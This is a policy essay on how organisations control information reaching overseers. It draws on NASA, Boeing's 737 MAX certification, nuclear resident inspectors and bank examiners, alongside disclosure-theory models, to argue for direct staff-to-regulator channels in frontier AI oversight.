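A press office can control what the public hears more easily than a liaison office can control what Congress hears, because legislators have rights and powers that the public lacks. Fourteen senators asked NASA's inspector general to investigate whether the agency's press office had suppressed research on climate change. Investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and read more than 10,000 pages. The resulting *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave the public.

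In December 2005, NASA's public affairs office refused to let James Hansen, a prominent climate scientist at the agency, give an interview to National Public Radio, partly because officials feared he would discuss policy as well as science. NASA blamed a junior political appointee, but the inspector general found that the appointee had acted in line with how the office generally managed climate news.

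The senior press officials said they had rejected or rewritten releases because there were too many of them and they were badly written or too technical. The inspector general found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive. But SpaceNews reported that the NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, expressed full confidence in the head of public affairs and dismissed the allegations against him as unsupported.

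The investigation also found that NASA had not interfered with the research itself, and that scientists continued to publish in journals and speak at conferences. In a related audit, none of the 287 NASA authors surveyed reported suppression of their research or knew a colleague who had experienced it. The press office could distort news releases but could not hide the science, because it did not control the journals. Even so, some scientists said they had censored themselves and others gave up on news releases, according to the passage quoted in ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion*.

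NASA's leaders apparently did not know about the problem until congressional staff and journalists told them. The inspector general found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had ordered it, and noted that the agency's leaders moved quickly to change the rules once they understood its extent. Scientists had no effective way to take disputes with the press office to anyone above it. As the single channel, the press office had therefore misled NASA's leaders as well as the public.

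Canada's government placed broader limits on its scientists. Departments under Prime Minister Stephen Harper commonly required them to refer journalists to communications staff, who could approve an interview, prepare a written reply or let the deadline pass. In November 2015 a new government told scientists that they could speak about their work, though departments kept their communications offices. The scientists' union later won a clause in its collective agreement that lets them talk about their research without being official media spokespeople.

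### What a private company can and cannot borrow

The executive-control argument does not apply to an AI developer. A president can claim that the Constitution limits Congress's power to interfere with his control over his subordinates, but a company's chief executive gets authority over staff from employment contracts and company law, which legislators can change. Legislators therefore have more freedom to create a direct channel out of OpenAI than out of the Pentagon.

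But they cannot do it with the laws described here. The Lloyd-La Follette Act protects civil servants, and a federal court held in 1990 that it does not cover government contractors, so a developer's staff would not gain its protection if their employer sold models to the military. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Developers' executives do not receive federal salaries, so Congress cannot withhold them. Developers' employees depend on private-sector whistleblower laws, which protect a narrower range of disclosures.

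A developer also has a stronger claim to its information than a government agency does. Investors and customers fund Anthropic's research, whereas taxpayers fund NASA's, and the agency's founding law requires it to share its results as widely as is practicable and appropriate. Civil servants have a right to tell legislators about any matter that concerns their employer. Giving AI researchers the same right would expose trade secrets that have no bearing on safety, so their right would have to specify which subjects it covered and who could receive the information.

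GAO's distinction between facts and official positions would apply easily to AI companies, because a researcher can describe a test result without speaking for the company. The conditions that GAO accepts for government staff need more care. If a company let researchers talk to regulators but required them to report every conversation or bring a company lawyer, a researcher who feared for her job might stay silent, as some NASA scientists did even though no one had directly ordered them to.

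## What changes when the party controlling the channel is the one being regulated?

A developer has a stronger reason to hide a finding than a government press office does, because hiding it may let the developer avoid a fine or keep a product on sale, while a press office usually spares someone embarrassment. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what an audience can learn from someone who holds the evidence and wants a particular verdict. They have found that how much it can learn depends heavily on whether it knows the evidence exists.

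### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that an interested party will sometimes voluntarily reveal everything. They were thinking mainly of sellers and buyers, but the argument also works for a developer and a regulator.

Suppose a developer tests a model's safety and gets a score from 1 to 10. The developer can show the regulator the result or stay silent, but it can't forge a better one. A developer with a 10 will show it. The regulator then knows that any silent developer has a 9 or less, and assumes the average, which is 5. A developer with a 9 doesn't want to be taken for a 5, so it discloses too. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down the scale, until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing. The regulator can therefore treat silence as the worst possible result.

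If this always worked, a single official channel would do little harm, because the developer would have to use it honestly. But it works only if the regulator knows that the developer has a result, can tell a real result from a fake, knows what the developer wants it to believe, and is willing to assume the worst about anyone who says nothing. Disclosure must also place no burden on the developer.

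Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Overseers rarely know which tests a company has run on its internal models, and a summary without the underlying data is hard to check. Disclosure can also do harm by revealing trade secrets or dangerous methods. So when a company doesn't disclose a result, a regulator can't tell whether the company is hiding a problem or protecting valuable information.

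*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models this second problem for companies and investors, where only the company knows what disclosure would cost it. As a result, companies may systematically disclose unfavourable news, which the simpler theory says they should not do. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when investors interpret disclosures imperfectly, a higher cost of disclosure can sometimes lead to more of it. Neither model is about safety regulators, but both are reasons not to assume that every silent company is hiding a failure, or that lowering the cost of disclosure will always produce more of it.

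### When the overseer cannot tell whether evidence exists

Ronald Dye relaxed a different condition in 1985. In his model, the company may have received no information, and if so, it can't prove that. A company with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one that knows nothing.

This example uses invented numbers. Let x be how favorable a developer's evidence about a model's safety is, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer has evidence with probability p. It wants the overseer to think as well of the model as possible, so it withholds any evidence below some threshold t and discloses the rest.

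The developer gains by disclosing only if its evidence is better than what the overseer would assume from silence. The threshold t must therefore equal the overseer's average estimate of a silent developer's model. Some silent developers have no evidence. They make up a share 1 − p of all cases, and their models average 1/2. The others have evidence below t. They make up a share pt, and their models average t/2. The overseer's estimate is the weighted average of the two groups:

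t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is:

t = s/(1 + s)

With p = 0.75, s is 0.5 and t is 1/3. The developer has evidence and hides it in 0.75 × 1/3 = 25% of all cases. In another 25% it has no evidence, so when the developer reports nothing, there is a 50% chance that it is hiding something.

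The overseer's estimate is right on average, because silent developers' models do average 1/3. But it is too low for the models nobody has tested, which average 1/2, and too high for those whose developers are hiding evidence, which average 1/6. An overseer who wants to stop the dangerous models will either miss some of them or punish developers who are hiding nothing.

The share of cases in which evidence stays hidden is s(1 − s). This is highest when p is 0.75, so the example shows the worst case. The share falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. If only one developer in a hundred lacked evidence, the others would still hide theirs in 9% of cases. Full disclosure returns only when the overseer is certain that the evidence exists.

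An overseer could gain a lot from a complete list of the tests a developer has run, even without the results. It could then ask for any missing result and assume the worst if the developer refused.

### What a direct channel adds

Now suppose that staff can report to the overseer directly, and that their reports expose withheld evidence half the time. If a developer withholds evidence of quality x, the overseer either learns x anyway or assigns the model m, its average estimate for silent developers. Withholding is therefore worth x/2 + m/2 to the developer on average. This is more than x whenever x is below m, so the developer still hides any evidence worse than what the overseer would assume.

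But the group of silent developers has changed, because half of those hiding evidence have dropped out of it. With p = 0.75, the equation becomes:

t = [0.25 × 1/2 + 0.375t × t/2] ÷ [0.25 + 0.375t]

This simplifies to 3t² + 4t − 2 = 0, so t is about 0.387. The developer now tries to hide evidence in 0.75 × 0.387 = 29.1% of cases and succeeds in half of them, or about 14.5% of all cases.

A channel that exposes half of all withheld evidence reduces hidden cases by less than half, from 25% to more than 12.5%, because it also leads more developers to withhold evidence. Once staff have exposed many of the developers with something to hide, a larger share of those who remain silent really have no evidence. The overseer therefore thinks better of silent developers, and developers with evidence between 0.333 and 0.387, who used to disclose it, now keep quiet.

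A penalty can reverse this effect. Suppose exposure also carries a penalty of 0.1 for the developer on the same scale, such as a fine or a loss of trust. The developer then withholds evidence only if x is below m − 0.1.

| Arrangement | Threshold t | Developer tries to hide evidence | Evidence stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct channel | 0.333 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Direct channel that exposes half | 0.387 | 29.1% | 14.5% |
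| Same channel with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.292 | 21.9% | 11.0% |

The effect of a penalty for withholding information depends on who receives it. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes Dye's later model, from 2017, in which higher damages for withholding information lead to less disclosure. Investors in that model expect compensation if a company has misled them, so they are less wary of a silent company, which then has less reason to speak. A fine paid to the government does not insure anyone in this way. The paper also describes a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which withholding bad news can damage a company's reputation. Companies in that model may disclose their worst news and hide news that is only moderately bad.

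The illustration favors direct channels by assuming that staff reports are always accurate. In reality, an engineer may misread a test. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) studies companies that can disclose their own news before outside news of uncertain accuracy arrives. They too disclose early only when their own news is favorable enough, partly because waiting keeps their options open. A developer might similarly wait to see whether a whistleblower comes forward and whether anyone believes her.

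### Sources with opposing interests

Overseers may be unable to draw the right conclusion from silence, or may lack the political support to act on it. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between interested parties can protect even an unsophisticated decision-maker. This protection requires that, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, someone who holds the relevant evidence prefers the right choice and is able to speak. A court relies on something similar when it hears lawyers for both sides.

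Competition between developers does not obviously meet this requirement. A rival may want regulators to know about a company's failures, but it usually can't see the company's internal tests, and it may also want weak rules. Campaigners may want strong rules but have even less evidence. In the Medicare dispute, Congress could at least compare two sets of estimates, but often only the developer holds its test results.

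A direct channel from employees to the regulator is valuable partly because employees have the evidence and some of them have different interests from management. However, an engineer whose savings are in company shares may want the regulator to hear good news as much as the chief executive does. Outside evaluators can have different interests, but this helps only if they see the evidence and can report it.

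### How Boeing employees came to work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe before airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA delegates some of this work to the manufacturers' employees. Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s, and a rule change in 2005 let whole organisations apply for it. Boeing received its current authorisation in 2009.

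Some Boeing employees have two roles. When they check a design or issue a certificate for the FAA, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays them and may also give them ordinary engineering duties. They are the FAA's main source of information on much of the work they check, so any influence Boeing has over them gives it some control over what the FAA learns.

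In October 2018, Congress required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an investigation showed that safety or the public interest called for a limit. The first 737 MAX crashed 24 days later. The new rule did not contribute to the accident, because the FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017. But Congress had been pushing the agency towards more delegation shortly before learning how badly delegation had worked.

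### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

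The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight.

In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. The committee found that their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately. It also found, as quoted by AirInsight, that in several instances Boeing's delegated staff failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some of those instances, an employee had raised the concern inside the company.

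In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee considered it "inconceivable and inexcusable" to withhold this from the FAA and customers, even though Boeing was not required to share it. Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

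According to the transportation department's inspector general, the FAA did not receive a full and clear explanation of MCAS, the flight control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, until January 2019. That was 22 months after the FAA had certified the aircraft and three months after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had described the system unclearly to some FAA officials and only partly to others.

Boeing had a commercial motive for keeping changes to the aircraft small. The committee found that Boeing left out one safety technology because of the cost and because including it might have jeopardised the company's plan for limited pilot training. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material.

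But the FAA's draft review concluded that the information Boeing had shared complied with FAA regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. A duty to answer the regulator's questions is not much use if the regulator doesn't know what to ask, and the FAA could not have asked about a simulator test it was unaware of.

The FAA made mistakes that better information would not have prevented. After the Lion Air crash, it removed a reference to MCAS from its draft emergency directive, so the FAA, like Boeing, left pilots unaware of the system. A direct channel gives an overseer better information, but the overseer still has to act on it.

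### Pressure on the delegated staff

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff. More than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, 80 per cent of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. When its members asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the results, he emphasised that 97 per cent of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. That figure is reassuring about training, but two-fifths of the staff felt pressure even though almost all of them knew how to report it. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer at the time, said that the company trained its managers on the subject, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's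 follow-up and agreed with its actions.

The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many employees approved something they believed was unsafe, and some may have called an ordinary deadline undue pressure. Still, a regulator that relies on a company's employees to act independently would want to know that so many of them found that difficult.

The case of Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, shows what can happen when a warning does reach the regulator. In June 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes, and recommended temporarily halting production. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop work in such circumstances, and by his account the executive replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

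Pierson retired early that August. He later took his concerns to Boeing's general counsel, chief executive and board, and to the FAA. The agency took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after public pressure from Congress. Muilenburg said Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns and replied to him, which Pierson denies. Boeing did not reduce the production rate in response.

The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, and he does not claim to know of any. But a direct channel isn't much use to an employee if the regulator answers five months later. The FAA needed staff with the time and authority to follow up on what he told them.

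### The 2020 law on direct contact

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act repealed the requirement to delegate fully and ordered changes to the programme that the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* calls extensive. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more power over the people who do the delegated work. The U.S. Code now sets rules for approving each new member of a company's delegated staff, and the FAA may not leave that approval to the company.

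Under the U.S. Code, neither the FAA nor a manufacturer may prohibit delegated staff from communicating with the agency or seeking its advice, or prohibit FAA staff from communicating with delegated staff. Applying this rule to the FAA is sensible because an agency's managers may also prefer to deal only with a company's managers. For the largest manufacturers, the FAA must also assign advisers who stay in regular contact with the delegated staff and monitor their work.

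A companion provision makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with delegated work, and lets the FAA fine the supervisor personally. But the U.S. Code defines interference narrowly, as conflicting duties and "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as harassment or threats. Quietly giving a difficult engineer a smaller raise may not qualify. Delegated staff must also report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates before passing the results to the FAA.

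The FAA's instructions fill some of these gaps, although the agency did not issue the first ones until September 2022, 21 months after the law. The FAA's *N 8100.19* (2024), the third version, treats changes to a person's pay, duties or location as interference if they are reprisals for reporting a concern. Companies must tell the agency about every allegation within two business days, before they finish investigating it. They must also survey all delegated staff anonymously once a year, asking whether they know of any unreported interference. Staff who don't trust the company's office can go directly to the FAA.

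The FAA expects its staff to ask the company's administrator, rather than use the direct channel, about schedules, programmes or corrective action, because the administrator is best placed to answer. A company can suggest that employees seek guidance internally first, and can share the FAA's answers so that everyone works to the same advice. But its manual must say that delegated staff are free to contact the agency "without restriction", so the company can use the official channel to coordinate communication but not to stop anyone from speaking.

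### Did the reforms work?

The same law required a panel of outside experts and FAA staff to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents, and held more than 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024.

Boeing had separated the management of its delegated staff from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Interviewees, including delegated staff, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to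 raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, some said they had missed an expected raise after reporting a safety concern. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

Boeing also controlled much of the panel's contact with the company. The law empowered the panel to enter Boeing's premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees, but the panel sent all its requests through two people Boeing had named. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from using assistants to examine documents and from publishing proprietary information. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. All this makes it harder to know how freely people spoke, though it doesn't prove that Boeing hid anything, and the panel still reached critical conclusions.

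The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing alone.

The record of fines suggests that pressure continued after the law changed. In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over alleged undue pressure on delegated staff at Boeing's South Carolina plant and related violations. The FAA later announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two such cases. In September 2025, the agency proposed another $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among hundreds of quality violations, it found that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated staff member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the staff member had already decided that the aircraft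 did not comply with the standards. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had introduced in 2024.

This last case is evidence both for and against the reforms. A supervisor's fear of a fine evidently did not prevent the pressure, but the regulator found out about it. Without knowing how many other incidents went unreported, nobody can say whether interference has become rarer. More reports could mean that more managers are misbehaving or that more employees trust the channel.

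### Why regulators still delegate

The usual argument for delegation is that manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could. They have worked on the design for years, have the data, and can check a change when it happens. An inspector who arrives at the end may see only the finished product and the documents the company chose to prepare.

The FAA also lacks the staff to replace them. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Elwell had reason to defend an arrangement his agency had approved, and Congress had reason to defend its own 2018 law. But after two crashes had killed 346 people, Congress repealed that law's requirement to delegate fully and still kept delegation itself.

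Both arguments apply to frontier AI. To repeat every test a developer runs, a government would need a great deal of computing power and would have to compete with developers for staff. Governments will therefore have to rely on company staff for at least some of their evidence.

However, expertise and capacity are reasons to let a company's employees do the work, not to let the company decide whether those employees can talk to the regulator. Direct contact takes far fewer resources than repeating the tests, and it helps the regulator find the few it should repeat. A regulator can also place its own staff on site, as nuclear and bank regulators do.

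The Boeing case is probably a fairly good test of how protected contact works under favourable conditions. Aviation has had detailed safety standards for decades, so an engineer who says an aircraft does not comply can point to the rule. An AI safety researcher may believe a model is dangerous even if it fails no existing standard. Managers could more easily describe her concern as a difference of opinion, and the regulator would find it harder to decide who was right.

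### Four ways to impede information about risk

A company can influence which evidence is created and how people interpret it, but disclosure theory mostly treats evidence as something a company either has or lacks. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, describe four kinds of practice that can keep overseers from understanding risks. They draw on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals.

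Information generation means influencing what research is done and how. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a tool for searching industry archives, notes that cigarette makers funded science that favoured cigarettes. A company can also avoid research that might produce bad news. Boeing acknowledged in December 2018 that it had not repeated several MCAS tests after a 2016 redesign gave the system more authority over the aircraft.

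In the illustration above, a developer that tests less has a lower p. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the overseer's estimate of a silent developer's model rises from 0.333 to about 0.464, close to the average for all models. If an industry seldom looks for problems, the overseer may therefore see silence as almost normal. A direct channel helps less here, because staff can't report the results of tests that nobody ran, though they can report that a manager cancelled one.

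Information visibility means controlling who sees the findings, both inside and outside the company. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator with what had appeared in journals. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they published three as clearly negative and 11 as though the results were positive, and left 22 unpublished. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the regulator had a list of them, which the overseer in Dye's model lacks.

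Companies can also limit what their own employees know. If a developer divides a risk assessment among teams that can't see each other's work, each employee may honestly tell a regulator that she knows of no serious problem. The overseer may then have to speak to several people to learn what one person could have told it at another company. Some of these divisions also protect secrets, so an overseer would need to ask why they exist.

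Perceived credibility concerns whether people believe the evidence. *INDRA* describes the tobacco industry as imitating academia, and the industry's American trade body, the Tobacco Institute, ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge". A company can also raise doubts about the people who bring bad news. According to the House committee, both Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots after the Lion Air crash. An AI developer may be right that a departing researcher saw only part of the evidence, but overseers can't judge that claim if the developer controls the rest.

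Information acknowledgment covers attempts to avoid or limit recognition of a risk. *INDRA* mentions "caution in writing" seminars that tobacco lawyers organised for people in the industry. If employees learn not to write down their concerns, the company can later say it had no record of them. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing resisted admitting that MCAS had design problems or that pilots needed significant training on it.

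These examples show what companies can do, but not how often they do it. Historians know a great deal about the tobacco industry because lawsuits exposed its archives, while companies that handled their findings honestly tend to leave less dramatic records. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI developers may have incentives to behave in the same way, which is a weaker claim than that they already do. Some developers have published unflattering findings about their own models.

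*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco as a warning. Litigation eventually revealed what the tobacco companies knew, but only after enormous harm to public health. Even when evidence was available, the companies managed to distort what the public believed, so transparency alone was not enough. The report argues that earlier disclosure, with independent verification, could also protect developers from some lawsuits.

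Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy. Governments could require certain experiments, move risk assessments to outside bodies and improve scientific oversight, which would produce evidence without relying on the company's goodwill. They could make existing evidence easier to disclose by limiting confidentiality protections and protecting people who report risks. They could also change the rules on liability and immunity or expand legal privileges.

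A privilege for safety studies seems at odds with limiting confidentiality, since it lets companies keep information private. But a company that expects every candid safety study to become evidence in a lawsuit has a reason not to commission one. US aviation law offers a compromise. It generally forbids the FAA from publicly releasing certain safety reports that companies submit voluntarily, unless the agency removes details that could identify the people or companies involved. The regulator may learn more this way, but the public has to trust it to use what it learns.

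## How do nuclear and bank regulators get information without going through management?

US nuclear and bank regulators station their own staff inside the companies they regulate. These inspectors and examiners can read records and question employees without asking management to approve each conversation, and the company can't dismiss them. The FAA, by contrast, gets much of its information about new airliners from Boeing's own employees. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, though in some ways the evaluators are closer to nuclear inspectors.

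### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, began placing resident inspectors at them in 1978 and extended the programme to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. At least two inspectors usually work full time at each site, and specialists from regional offices visit for particular inspections.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a nuclear plant's operator to give inspectors a rent-free office for their exclusive use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The office must have full access to the facility and be private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the people inside. The NRC supplies the communication equipment.

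The most important clause, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, gives a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". For example, if a mechanic can enter a room without an escort, the inspector can too. Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC reworded the clause to stress the comparison with employees after commenters on a draft recommended it.

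The operator must also ensure that its staff don't announce an inspector's arrival unless she asks them to. Managers therefore have less time to tidy up or brief the people she will question.

An inspector who sees the same people every day for years may come to share their view of the plant, so the NRC normally limits a posting to seven years. Federal ethics rules also forbid inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in companies on an NRC list that includes plant operators. These ethics rules remove one reason to go easy on the company, though they can't prevent friendships.

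### Nuclear workers' right to contact the regulator

Two inspectors can't watch a whole power plant, so the NRC also depends on workers to report problems. Congress gave these workers legal protection in 1978. In 1984 the NRC reminded employers that its rules forbid discrimination against workers who tell it about possible violations. The Department of Labor had recently received a number of complaints, and the NRC suspected that some employers didn't know their responsibilities.

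A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The NRC can separately fine the operator or suspend its licence.

Under another part of the rule, 10 CFR 50.7(f), no agreement about pay or conditions of employment, including one that settles a worker's retaliation complaint, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" the worker from giving information to the NRC (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The word "discourage" is important because a company rarely needs an outright ban when it could offer generous severance pay to anyone who promises to be discreet. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had the same rule for newer types of plant licence. The SEC has a similar rule about contact with its own staff.

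Most workers with a concern tell a supervisor first. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises a 1986 letter to Duke Power in which the agency took the position that the law protects these internal reports even if the worker never contacts the NRC. A federal appeals court had ruled otherwise in 1984, and Congress settled the question in 1992 by adding internal reports to the statute. Without that protection, a company could dismiss an engineer for complaining to her manager before she contacted the regulator.

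A policy statement from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1996) says workers should feel free to raise concerns with both their management and the agency. The NRC holds operators primarily responsible for safety, so it wants their internal reporting systems to work, but workers can go to the NRC without using those systems first.

### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. It was not designed for that purpose, but it held, and no accident followed.

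The corrosion had probably taken years, and NRC inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. They couldn't easily see the damage, because the lid is inaccessible while the reactor is running and insulation covers most of it. But there were other signs. Rust-coloured deposits clogged radiation monitor filters within days instead of weeks, and boric acid repeatedly coated the plant's air coolers. During a refuelling stop in 2000, the operator's staff recorded deposits on the lid itself.

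An NRC task force concluded later in 2002 that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. Inspectors knew about some of the deposits but did not follow up on them. A 2004 GAO review reached a similar conclusion. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer and so scrutinized it less, and many of its staff didn't think boric acid on a hot surface would cause serious corrosion. The inspectors' procedures did not include checking how the operator controlled such corrosion.

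The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In autumn 2001, after another plant had found nozzle cracks, the NRC asked operators about them, and FirstEnergy gave it false information about past inspections of the lid. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005. The next year, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency.

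NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but they let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this and defended his staff's judgement about safety.

Better access would have made little difference at Davis-Besse, since the inspectors could already walk around the plant and read its records. They needed time to investigate and the knowledge that boric acid deposits were a warning. An AI evaluator could similarly read a log of a model's odd behaviour and accept the developer's view that it was harmless. An independent source inside the company helps only if she is willing to doubt the company's explanation.

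### How bank examiners get their information

Several agencies supervise US banks, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve, which oversees the companies that own banks and some banks directly. Under section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, an OCC examiner may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath, so the bank can't refer difficult questions to its press office instead.

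Regulators must examine most large banks on site at least once a year. They keep dedicated teams at the largest banks all year, and these examiners read internal reports and meet managers while decisions are being made. Senior examiners generally can't work for a bank they recently oversaw until a year after leaving the agency, which reduces the temptation to treat a future employer leniently.

Congress also lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against other parties, which removes one reason for banks to withhold their lawyers' advice. Congress could give AI developers the same protection if it wanted regulators to see the developers' legal analysis of a safety incident.

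Legal access doesn't give examiners technical knowledge. In May 2026, US regulators paused some examinations of banks' cyber defences after the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reported that large banks with access to the model, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, had set up secretive teams to work with it, while the OCC was running its own trial. People familiar with the matter said examiners were still talking to the banks about cyber risks and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

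### Confidential supervisory information

Bank examiners publish very little of what they learn. Their reports, the ratings they give banks and their letters about problems are confidential supervisory information. Under Federal Reserve rules, this information belongs to the Federal Reserve, even when it is in the bank's own files. The bank may share it with its directors, its staff and certain advisers, but usually needs permission to show it to anyone else, so it can't advertise an excellent rating.

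Banks can face heavy penalties for using their regulator's confidential information. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had worked as an examiner obtained such information from a former colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Goldman dismissed him, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The firm paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015, and the Federal Reserve fined it $36.3 million in 2016.

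The usual defence of this secrecy is that publishing a bad rating could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Bankers may also be franker if they expect their answers to stay confidential. Both reasons are plausible, but secrecy also protects the regulator from criticism. If the public can't read the warnings, it can't tell whether examiners missed a problem or found it and did nothing.

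When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this only when the Federal Reserve released the records in a review seven weeks later. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and were too slow to make it fix the ones they did identify. The bank's published accounts already showed large losses on its bonds, so secrecy was not the only reason depositors were surprised. But because the warnings were secret, nobody outside could have asked the Federal Reserve why so many remained open.

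Bank regulators generally have to publish their final enforcement orders, and the Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. An AI regulator could keep attack methods confidential but publish the number of serious warnings a developer had not resolved. The concern that disclosure could cause a bank run is a weak reason to hide that number, because a model doesn't fail when its users lose confidence in it.

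### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of the team that supervised Goldman Sachs. She examined how the firm handled conflicts of interest, such as when a bank advises a company on a sale while owning part of the buyer. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy. By her account, her managers pressed her to change that finding and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

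Michael Silva, who led the team, had told her that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. So the disagreement was partly about whether a weak policy counts as a policy, and reasonable examiners can differ on that.

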